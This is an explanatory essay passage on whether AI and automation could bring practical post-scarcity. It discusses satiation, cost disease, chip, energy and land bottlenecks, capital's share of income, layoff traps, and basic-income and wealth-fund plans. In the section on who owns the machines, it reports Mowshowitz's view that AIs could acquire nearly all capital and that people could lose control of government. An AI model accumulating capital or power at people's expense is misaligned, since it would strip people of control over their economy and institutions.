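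The model also shows that satiation can make machine-made goods much less scarce. With output of 100 and only ten kinds of goods, one more machine-made good is worth about one eight-thousandth of its initial value. The goods are not strictly free, but few people would bother to charge for them. With a hundred kinds at the same output, one more good is worth as much as it was at the start, so machine-made goods are still as scarce.

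People are nevertheless much better off with a hundred kinds. They get about 63 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, compared with 10 with only ten kinds. So an economy in which people still want more may serve them better than one in which they have had enough. This conclusion depends on each new invention being as good as the old ones. Galbraith would have disputed that, and the model also leaves out rivalry and the limited hours in a day.

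### What data would help

Imas complains that economists have hardly any data on how demand for different goods responds to prices and incomes. He wants surveys that ask people how much they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and how much for the same service with a person doing a particular task. To test his forecast, researchers would have to compare people at different incomes and repeat the survey over many years. If people became willing to pay less for the human version as they got used to machines, the relational sector would probably stay small.

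Testing Trammell's forecast requires a record of how much people spend on products that didn't exist ten years earlier, and how much human work goes into those products. A study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which Trammell discusses in his Forethought essay, comes closest. Hubmer divided American spending into 362 goods. At any one time, richer households spent a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour, as Imas says. Yet labour's share of income fell as the country grew richer, because new technology kept letting people use machines in more ways.

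This evidence favours Trammell so far, but it covers a period in which machines could not do most human work. Better data could settle how much people value a human nurse or teacher, but not what people will want in 2100. Nobody can survey people about products that have not been invented, and AI may change how fast new ones appear.

### Limited needs and endless wants

Practical post-scarcity requires output to grow faster than the cost of essentials and ordinary goods, but it doesn't require wants to end. Suppose a country produces $60,000 per person a year, and a decent supply of these goods costs $20,000, a third of that. If output grows eightfold, as Keynes imagined, and the goods still cost $20,000, they take up only about 4 per cent of output. The country could provide them to everyone and leave the other 96 per cent for people to spend on inventions and handmade furniture, or to bid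 for lakeside houses.

The cost of a decent supply probably won't stay the same, because people's idea of a necessity changes. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but that a day labourer of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone without a phone today may struggle to find work or use a bank. But if the cost doubled while output grew eightfold, it would take only about 8 per cent of output.

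Health care is a harder case because staying alive is an absolute need, if anything is, but has no obvious point of satiation. Americans spent about 5 per cent of their national income on health in 1960 and now spend about 18 per cent. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that it is sensible for people to spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer, since a third car adds little enjoyment, while an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they already have. A rich country could therefore promise everyone food, clean water and vaccines long before it could promise every treatment that might add a month to someone's life.

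## What stays scarce when machines do the work

Medical treatment may stay costly because it requires doctors, hospitals and years of research. Other things have become so cheap that people hardly notice what they cost. Light is the best-documented example, and its history is some of the strongest evidence for the technologists' side.

### The price of light

In the 1990s William Nordhaus set out to measure how much light an hour's work had bought at different times in history. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned wood in front of a light meter, then bought a Roman lamp and filled it with sesame oil. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would give as much light as a modern bulb gives in 54 minutes. By the 1990s, sixty hours of work bought 52 years of light from that bulb, about 500,000 times as much.

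In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1996) calculated that ordinary price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. These indexes track the prices of goods such as candles and bulbs, but households want light, and each new kind of lamp gave more of it for the money.

People responded to cheaper light by using much more of it. According to Our World in Data, the average person in Britain used 1,100 lumen-hours in 1800, about what one candle gives in 85 hours, and 13 million in 2000. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the price fell about 3,000-fold over the same two centuries, so spending on light per person rose after inflation. Incomes rose faster than that spending. By the 1990s, according to Nordhaus's figures in Econlife, a typical middle-class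 urban household spent less than 1 per cent of its income on light.

Light is still not a free good, because even with good LED bulbs, producing 13 million lumen-hours takes about 130 kilowatt-hours of electricity that could run something else. But light is a clear case of practical post-scarcity, which people in rich countries reached while still paying electricity bills.

Computing has become cheaper even faster. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, and American income per person still grows at about 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years. His explanation is that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

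### How one input can hold back the rest

Suppose people want two kinds of goods. Machines make X, and Z is something machines cannot multiply. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is:

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/X + 0.5/Z}$$

With Z fixed at 1, more machine-made goods have these effects:

| Machine-made goods (X) | Total output (Y) | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Price of one unit of Z |
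|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |

Even unlimited X only doubles output. If X is furniture and Z is floor space, a family gains from a better sofa, but a hundredth sofa is no use without more rooms. Output is capped because the two goods are poor substitutes. With an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold rise in X would multiply output by ten, and output would have no upper limit as X kept growing.

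The last two columns illustrate cost disease, which William Baumol described in 1967. Suppose lamp workers go from making 10 lamps an hour to making 100, and their pay rises from $10 an hour to $100. Lamps still cost $1 each. Barbers still give two haircuts an hour, but they would leave for the lamp factory unless their pay rose too, so their pay also rises to $100 an hour and a haircut goes from $5 to $50. Nobody is worse off, since an hour's pay still buys two haircuts and now buys 100 lamps instead of 10. But haircuts take up a growing share of spending, and the economy grows more slowly than the lamp industry.

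Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In one version of their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, until people do almost none of them. Growth stays steady, and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive, while everything the machines do has become cheap. Growth in this model depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

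Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". They give a formula for the gain from making some tasks unlimited, where s is those tasks' share of total costs and σ is the elasticity:

$$\text{output after} \div \text{output before} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

A share of one-half and an elasticity of 0.5 give the doubling in the table. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at the same elasticity, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all the work people do at computers, which they put at a third of the economy. Output rises by about 19 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple at 0.75. The result depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only from an economy in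 which people still do most of the work.

The formula also treats displaced workers as idle. If Z in the table were something people make, and half the workforce had been making X, those workers could switch to Z once machines took over X. Z would double, and the ceiling on output would rise from 2 to 4. For computer work, the gain would be about 48 per cent instead of 19 if displaced staff could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them. But if Z is lakeside land, more workers can't add to it, so what the bottleneck consists of matters as much as its size.

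### Whether the weak links disappear

Past growth came largely from removing weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, productivity growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. The figure is rough because they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when.

They then simulate the future, this time letting workers move. If AI continues the long-run pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the critic Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner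 than Jones considers. Earlier automation is plausible for cognitive work, where AI has recently advanced much faster than the computer industry's history would suggest, but less so for physical work.

Theory cannot settle whether the last weak link will disappear, because each model's conclusion follows from what it assumes about the hardest task. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over every task, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because machines keep improving as data accumulates. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep working even with unlimited computing power, provided at least one essential physical task is impossible for machines at any cost. The speed of automation may also matter. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation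 advances quickly enough.

Software already provides a small test. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads had not risen to match. With an elasticity of 0.5, these figures would fit the formula if writing code made up about 36 per cent of the cost of a release. Even unlimited code would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. This estimate is rough because 180 per cent is the top of the range and some of the extra code may be worthless. AI may also learn to do the testing and planning that hold releases back, but it is harder to see how it would give users more time to try new programs.

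### Chips

The bottleneck most people noticed in 2026 was in memory chips, which AI data centres use in huge numbers. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term contracts and orders for AI now take up about half of the world's capacity to make memory, according to InternetUA's *Смартфони знову подорожчають* (2026). Phone makers have to compete for the rest. Gangwar (2026) reports IDC's December forecast in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. It predicts that phone shipments will fall 14 per cent in 2026 and another 12.6 per cent in 2027, to 953 million, the fewest since 2012. IDC expects the average phone price to rise nearly 29 per cent in 2026 and 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682.

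Part of that rise comes from a drop in the number of cheap phones sold. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to 180 million in 2027, which would raise the average price even if no other phone changed in price. But it also expects manufacturers to charge 10 to 30 per cent more. AI has made phones less plentiful for now, mostly for people who can afford only the cheapest ones.

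*The 'cheap smartphone era is over' and price hikes are 'permanent'* (Schoon, 2026) reported an August forecast that the increases would last. IDC's own December figures suggest a long delay instead. Prices peak in the second quarter of 2028, and the shortage eases later that year as new factories open, though IDC doubts that prices will quickly return to their old level. These forecasts are not very stable. *The budget Android phone is quietly on its way to extinction* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that in August IDC had expected shipments to fall by 16.7 per cent in 2026. Memory prices have also reversed before, more than doubling in 2016 and 2017 and then falling by more than half by the end of 2019, after manufacturers had expanded and demand had weakened.

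The chips that run AI models are a harder case. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and has since sold much better chips, which would normally make the older one lose value. Yet an H100 cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, because AI models had improved so much that an hour on the same chip could do more valuable work. The world had far more computing power, but demand for it had grown even faster. New factories will end a shortage only if demand stops growing faster than supply, and nobody knows when that will happen with AI.

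### Energy and minerals

Electricity is the next constraint on AI. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, cite International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before. Their use is on course to rise from about 485 terawatt-hours to 950 by 2030, which is only about 3 per cent of what the world generates today. The immediate problem is a lack of grid connections, gas turbines and transformers. Factories and building crews can supply all of these, so this bottleneck too is temporary, but a delay of several years matters for forecasts of abundance by 2036.

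Energy use has a physical limit, but it is far away. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 460 years to reach that level. If it doubled every year, as the fastest estimates for self-copying factories imply, it would take about 13, and waste heat would become a serious problem sooner. But at that limit people would be using thousands of times as much energy as today, far more than practical post-scarcity requires.

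As with copper, the supply of minerals is limited less by how much is in the ground than by the time it takes to open a mine or build a refinery. Candelon and colleagues mention gallium, of which China refines about 99 per cent. Gallium occurs in the ore that many countries use to make aluminium, so other countries could extract it too. Until they build the plants, China's government can make it scarce for everyone else.

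### Trust and time

When ChatGPT appeared, demand on one large freelancing platform fell by about 30 per cent for translation into Western European languages, and by half for the most routine writing. Candelon and colleagues conclude that competent text had never been the scarce ingredient. They argue that clients still pay for judgement and for a person who will answer for mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls verification the ultimate weak link, because even if AI does 99 per cent of the work on a project, people still have to do the 1 per cent that involves checking it.

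That limit is less strict than it sounds. By Binder's reasoning about the last human tasks, output could grow a hundredfold before checkers ran short. Computers can also do some of the checking, and they can do it perfectly for mathematical proofs written in a suitable language. They cannot give the same kind of proof that a bridge design suits the town that ordered it. Some human checks exist because the law requires a doctor's or engineer's signature, and legislatures could drop that requirement if machines built up a good enough record. Trust therefore looks like a bottleneck that could last decades in some fields and only a few years in others.

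Time is harder to make abundant. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1965 that the full cost of a good includes the time people need to enjoy it. Suppose a film costs $10 and lasts two hours, and the viewer could earn $30 an hour instead. The full cost is $70. If the film became free, the cost would fall only to $60. Someone who no longer works loses no wages but still gives up two hours they could have spent with friends or reading. Machines can save time on chores, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that medical research with AI might give people several more decades of healthy life. Even with that extra time, people would still have to choose how to spend each hour.

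### Land

Land in places where people want to live is the clearest lasting bottleneck, and it matters for practical post-scarcity because everyone needs a home. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in 2017 that house prices in 14 rich countries hardly rose, after inflation, between 1870 and the middle of the twentieth century, and then climbed steeply. Rising land prices accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase after the Second World War. The economists think house prices had stayed flat partly because railways and steamships brought so much new land within reach.

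Technology can do something similar again. Robots could build taller blocks of flats, and driverless cars could make long commutes less tiresome. Governments could also allow more building in the many expensive cities where planning rules limit the number of homes. None of this would create more lakefront in the same town, and Ikeuchi's list of things that will stay scarce also includes social status and political influence.

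Cheaper construction might not make homes cheaper. Suppose a house sells for $400,000, half for the building and half for the plot. If robots cut the cost of building by 90 per cent, the house could sell for $220,000. But if the town has no more plots and the same families still have $400,000 to spend on housing, they could bid the price of a plot up to $380,000, which would bring the total back to $400,000. How far they bid it up depends on what else they want to do with the money.

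### When scarcity rents rise

A scarcity rent is income that an owner receives because what they own cannot easily be reproduced. The extra $180,000 for the plot is an example. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) examines when automation raises such rents.

The model has three goods. Machines make one of them, in competitive markets, at a cost that falls towards zero. Another is in fixed supply, like land. The third is a general resource, which people can either enjoy directly or turn into machine-made goods. Song assumes that everyone divides whatever they do not spend on machine-made goods between the fixed good and the general resource in the same proportions. The total rent on the fixed good is then:

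$$pS = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}(M - qX)$$

Here p is the price of the fixed good and S its quantity, M is the total amount of the general resource, and qX is the part of it that goes into machine-made goods. The ratio β/γ is how much people care about the fixed good relative to the general resource. Suppose that ratio is 1, M is 100 and machine-made goods take up 60. If automation then cuts their cost to a tenth, the outcome depends on how many more of them people buy:

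| Machine-made goods people buy | Resource used to make them | Total rent on the fixed good |
|---|---|---|
| The original amount, at the original cost | 60 | 40 |
| 5 times as many, at a tenth of the cost | 30 | 70 |
| 10 times as many | 60 | 40 |
| 15 times as many | 90 | 10 |

Rent rises only if total spending on machine-made goods falls, so Candelon and colleagues' claim that AI relocates scarcity is right only in some circumstances. If everyone is alike, rent rises when a 1 per cent increase in machine-made goods lowers the value of an additional unit by more than 1 per cent. The sooner people have enough of what machines make, the more they bid for land. New products reduce those bids by giving people something else to buy.

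Song's treatment of computing helps to explain the rents on H100 chips. If demand for AI's output is fixed, better methods let the same chips meet it more and more easily, and in a simulation the rent on them falls from 64 to almost nothing. If chips instead limit output to less than people want, the rent persists, and in a simulation of this case it rises from 446 to 607. Both simulations use invented economies, so only the contrast between their results is useful. So far, the rents on H100s look like the second case.

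The model leaves out wages, market power and any growth in the supply of the fixed good. In practice, the supplies of chips and transformers do grow, so much of what their owners earn is what the British economist Alfred Marshall called a quasi-rent, which lasts only until rivals can build more. Rivals can't build more land, so landowners can keep earning rent, which makes it important who owns the land.

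### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked several groups how fast the American economy would grow. They surveyed people between October 2025 and February 2026. They also asked for forecasts in a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. The figures are the median forecasts of yearly growth over the five years leading up to each date:

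| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2050, all things considered | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with a record of high accuracy | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. AI has advanced quickly since they answered, so that figure may be too low. This progress alone doesn't refute their forecast of 3.5 per cent, because that forecast already assumes very capable machines. The experts disagreed mostly about what such machines would do to the economy rather than how soon they would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the wider dispute to the same source, since economists treat weak links as serious constraints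 on growth.

Growth of 3.5 per cent a year would multiply output by about 2.4 in 25 years, while Binder's fully automated factories could double it in one or two years. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and the forecasters mentioned slow adoption and possible shortages of infrastructure. Those are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of only 3.5 per cent twenty years after robots can work in any factory, unless land, law or another lasting bottleneck holds the economy back. The forecasters were unsure, and the economists' range for 2050 in this scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent.

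Slow growth in measured output would also not rule out practical post-scarcity. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease can hold down total growth while AI transforms large parts of the economy and living standards rise a great deal. In the table with X and Z, output never doubles, but people end up with a hundred times as many machine-made goods. If those goods include food, clothes, electricity and medicines, everyone could have plenty. Housing in popular cities is more likely to stay scarce, as is care if people insist on having it from other people.

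### Whether choice itself implies scarcity

The Mises Institute's *The End of Scarcity* argues that scarcity can persist even if every bottleneck is eventually removed, because anyone who can imagine several futures but bring about only one must rank them and give up the rest. This applies to people, to AI systems and to a civilisation that captures all the energy of its star, which would still have to divide that energy between interstellar travel and vast simulations. According to the essay, machines may end hunger and automate labour, but new ambitions will replace old ones, much as AI companies with more computing power than ever still have to choose between training a larger model and running the one they have.

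Limited time rules out strict post-scarcity, at least for beings like us, because anyone who can think of two ways to use an hour has to give up one to do the other. Robbins's creatures with modest aims would be an exception only if they never wanted to do two things at once.

The argument that every choice means giving something up does not show that people will always need markets or money. Someone deciding how to spend an evening gives up the alternatives but needs no price to decide. People need prices when they compete for the same things, and how much of that competition remains depends on the bottlenecks.

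It also doesn't show how harmful scarcity will be. By the essay's definition, a person choosing between two free concerts on the same night faces scarcity, and so does a parent choosing between food and medicine. Advocates of practical post-scarcity want no parent to face that choice, but they don't object to the concertgoer's.

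## Whether abundant production reaches everyone

A parent may have to choose between food and medicine even when the shops are full of both, because shops respond only to effective demand, which is demand backed by money. Most adults get their money by working, or depend on someone who works. If machines did the same work for less, output could rise sharply while these people lost the income they need to buy it.

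Fortune (2026) reported in September that labour's share of American output had fallen to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom, and said the share could fall below 50 per cent. A smaller share need not mean lower pay, since half of a large output can be more than two-thirds of a small one, but automation could still lower wages.

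### When more machines raise wages

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth keeps concentrating unless something like a war or a heavy tax interrupts it, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. Extra hammers, like the castaway's second net, are of little use without more people to swing them, so as owners accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls and wages rise.

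Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another oasis. But if they all dig until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has been a poor substitute for labour in the United States.

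They expect AI and robotics to reverse this, because robots can do the work without human workers. Robots would therefore stay useful as their numbers grew, and the owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent.

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines which of these happens. Suppose capital starts with a third of income and the number of workers stays the same. The formula used earlier for Soviet industry then gives these results, with wages starting at 1:

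| Capital per worker | Elasticity 0.5: owners' share | Wages | Elasticity 2: owners' share | Wages | Perfect substitutes: owners' share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 33% | 1 | 33% | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 10 times | 5% | 2.0 | 61% | 1.7 | 83% | 1 |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 2.2 | 83% | 4.0 | 98% | 1 |

With an elasticity of substitution of 2 between machines and labour, owners end up with 83 per cent of income, yet wages quadruple. Autor and Kausik (2026) study this combination of a falling labour share and rising wages in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Workers gain nothing only when machines are perfect substitutes for labour.

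Workers can also lose, because nobody will pay a person much more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. If robots get cheaper, pay falls too. This can happen before machines can do every job. If too few jobs remain that only people can do, the other workers must compete with machines, and their applications for the human-only jobs push down pay there too. But Trammell and Patel don't claim that wages must collapse. In a note added in January, they say wages could even be very high in a world that no longer needed human labour.

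### Whether capital takes everything

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but thinks a rise to 70 or 80 per cent is very different from a rise to 100. He points out that a share of 100 per cent requires either that capital be a perfect substitute for labour or that it grow without limit. Capital grows without limit only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward the saver for waiting, however many machines already exist.

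Suppose the elasticity is 2, capital is initially worth two and a half years' output, 5 per cent of it wears out each year, and savers require a return of 3 per cent after covering that wear. An extra dollar of capital must then produce at least 8 cents a year. It produces about 13 cents at the start but only 8 once the capital stock has grown a little over sixfold, when people stop accumulating. At that point, owners of capital receive 56 per cent of income, and wages are 50 per cent higher than at the start.

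Albrecht calls the outcome in which labour gets nothing a "knife-edge", but this example suggests otherwise. If machines were twice as productive, an extra dollar of capital would always produce at least about 9 cents, and accumulation would never stop.

He also argues that rapid progress makes machines obsolete, so investors in AI hardware might need to earn 33 per cent a year. But machines become obsolete because newer ones are better value, which also means each dollar saved buys more. Machines also don't always lose value as they age, since rents on old H100 chips rose. Land is a stronger reason to expect a limit. Trammell and Patel put natural resources, excluding urban land, at about 5 per cent of world income today. They accept that this share would eventually approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet. Landowners would then collect the income that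 had gone to robot owners.

### Who owns the machines

If everyone owned an equal part of the machines, it would not matter much that wages had become a tiny share of income. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. The richest 1 per cent hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households own, and the bottom half hold 1 per cent. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

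Differences in saving would widen these gaps. Suppose two families each have $100,000 and earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth. One reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other reinvests half. After fifty years the first family is about 33 times as rich as the second. But the second has $11.7 million, so inequality and living standards have risen together.

In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that inequality matters mainly because wealth can buy power. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he finds it absurd to imagine AI that can replace people at everything while assuming that people will still own the capital, run the governments and enforce today's property rights. Mowshowitz expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital if the law lets them own any.

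This objection is more serious than Albrecht's, because almost every plan for sharing the output relies on a government that people control. Mowshowitz is right that Trammell and Patel assume people will keep this control, though he doesn't prove that they will lose it.

Even if people keep control, those in poor countries may have little claim on the machines. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their underused workers more productive. If a factory needs no workers, cheap labour is no reason to build it in a poor country. Trammell and Patel therefore expect catch-up growth to slow or end, except perhaps in places with especially useful natural resources.

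### Firms that lay off their own customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a precise version of Fresco's theory that competition makes firms automate away the jobs that give their own customers an income.

In one model, several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, a saving of $70. Each task is harder to automate than the last, so the extra setup cost rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the final one. A displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, leaving a loss of $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry $35 in sales.

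With seven firms, each bears only $5 of that loss. The share of tasks that a firm automates is:

$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ the sales lost to the whole industry, N the number of firms and k the set-up cost of the final task. Each firm automates (70 − 5)/100, or 65 per cent, of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales, stop at 35 per cent and all earn more. Foreseeing the problem does not get them to 35 per cent, because each firm earns more at 65 per cent whatever the others do.

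The result is milder than Fresco's collapse. In the basic model, wages and profits fall in money terms, but AI produces exactly as much as the workers did, and firms sell all of it at a lower price. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also test the objection that owners spend money too. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms would still automate about 61 per cent of tasks.

Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales other firms lose when that task is automated. In the example, a tax of $30 reduces automation to 35 per cent. A basic income or a tax on profits would not reduce it, because neither changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. For anyone who wants machines to do the work, this is a weak objection to a basic income, which is meant to pay people and can do so without slowing automation.

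Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. The telltale sign of such a crisis would be falling profits during mass layoffs. So far the American figures show the opposite, with Fortune reporting record profit margins alongside the record low in labour's share.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies the same danger for a whole economy. Automation moves income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who save more. If policymakers do nothing, the economy can fall into a slump like the one Keynes described, even though productivity has risen. In their model, a central bank that keeps everyone employed turns the slump into a boom, and workers eventually consume more than before. But this policy causes inflation at first and may later require interest rates below zero, so Fornaro and Wolf would add employment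 subsidies or labour tax cuts. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht responds to predictions of an endless spiral of layoffs by arguing that falling prices would slow it, since people buy more when goods get cheaper. That applies only to people who have some money. Mowshowitz, responding to a similar faith in markets, says that prices would fall and quality would rise, but people without enough capital would still starve.

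### What a small income would buy

How much people without wages would need depends on which prices fall. Suppose a tenant spends $1,000 a month on rent and $1,000 on ordinary goods such as food, clothes and electricity. If machines cut the price of those goods by 90 per cent, to $100, while the rent stays the same, the tenant still needs $1,100 a month.

| Monthly income | Left after rent | Baskets before | Baskets after |
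|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| $1,500 | $500 | 0.5 | 5 |
| $1,100 | $100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $900 | Cannot pay the rent | – | – |

The tenant's old way of life now costs $1,100, which is 45 per cent less than before, not 90 per cent less. Someone with $900 could buy nine baskets but could not pay the rent.

Tenants may also bid up rent, as the families in the earlier example did with building plots. Rent could then reach $1,900, and a tenant with $2,000 could again afford only one basket. But people who no longer work don't have to live near a job, so many could move somewhere cheaper.

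Paying every American $1,100 a month would take about 15 per cent of today's output, or half that share if the dollar value of output doubled. That would be a large but not impossible programme. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough in the much richer world that Trammell and Patel describe. The claim that small transfers could support everyone is therefore strong, provided that rents don't absorb the transfers.

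Modest savings could also be enough. The tenant needs $13,200 a year, which requires $264,000 in savings at 5 per cent interest but only $66,000 at 20 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5 per cent. That would make saving before full automation more valuable, nearly the opposite of Musk's suggestion that saving could become pointless. Higher interest rates would not help the quarter of Americans who have no savings.

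Trammell and Patel consider an ordinary house a poor investment for such a future, because robots have little use for one. It would still be good insurance, because an owner with no mortgage would need only $100 a month for the basket, plus repairs and property tax. A mortgage makes owning a house riskier, because a debt fixed in dollars does not shrink when prices and wages fall. Lichtenberg reports that Musk expects falling prices to become the main economic problem.

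### Ways to share the output

Under Fresco's plan, nobody would need a transfer because the resources would belong to everyone. This assumes that the public can take over the world's farms and factories, and that the people running them remain answerable to everyone else. Public ownership doesn't require central planning. Trammell and Patel note that a state could own all the capital and let AI-run firms compete, each responding to the prices that affect it, while citizens received cash. This would remove private owners but keep prices, which Fresco wanted to abolish.

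Musk's universal high income depends on enormous growth. If prices would otherwise fall, a government could create money and hand it out without causing inflation, but only up to a point. The American money supply is about $22 trillion. If output grew by 10 per cent a year and people held the same amount of money relative to their incomes, the government could add about $2.2 trillion a year, or $6,500 per person. That is about half of what the tenant needs, and the rest would have to come from taxes or government-owned property.

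Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a basic income funded by taxes on companies or capital gains. The tax would need a broad base. In 2025 he suggested a 3 per cent tax on AI companies' revenue. On $1 trillion of annual sales, that would raise $30 billion, less than $100 a year for each American. Capital gains are a larger base, but governments usually tax them only when owners sell, and rich owners can borrow against their shares instead.

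Owners can also invest in countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors earn 5 per cent and send all new investment to such a country, it will have twice as much of their capital as the country they are leaving in around a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes a year or less. They therefore want a worldwide progressive tax on capital, though they admit that governments would find it hard to agree on one.

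Albrecht replies that even a worldwide tax cannot stop people from saving less. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half, an investment must earn 10 per cent before anyone will fund it. Fewer machines get built, and wages fall. This is a good reason for caution while most people still live by wages. But the government could give workers the revenue from the tax, so they need not end up worse off.

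Taxes on land avoid both problems, since owners can neither move land nor produce less of it. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn too little for such a tax to keep inequality in check. A minimum income is a more modest goal, but five per cent of American output would be about $4,500 per person, a third of what the tenant needs.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a public wealth fund in 2021. Each year, large companies would contribute shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. Altman estimated that within a decade the fund could pay every American adult about $13,500 a year, slightly more than the tenant needs. Payments would grow as companies and land gained value, so the plan suits a world where most of the output goes to the owners of capital. The plan depends on future governments not diverting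 the fund's money. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly set the dividend below the traditional formula to spend the money on other things.

In 2024 Altman suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, to use, sell or donate. Such a share would keep its value only if computing power stayed scarce. If AI became as cheap as artificial light, people could afford all the AI they wanted, but selling their share would not cover their rent. A fund that owned land as well as chips would protect them better.

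### Khosla's condition

All these plans need political support, which Khosla also made a condition of Musk's forecast. Lichtenberg explains that Khosla sees producing abundance and finding the will to distribute it fairly as separate problems. Progress on the first might make the second harder. Some scholars argue that democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise, and people the economy doesn't need cannot threaten to strike.

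Trammell and Patel are more hopeful and think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. They also suggest that even if nobody needed people's labour, people could keep some power through their ability to do damage, for example with engineered viruses. Mowshowitz expects people to lose that leverage too, after which anything they received would be charity.

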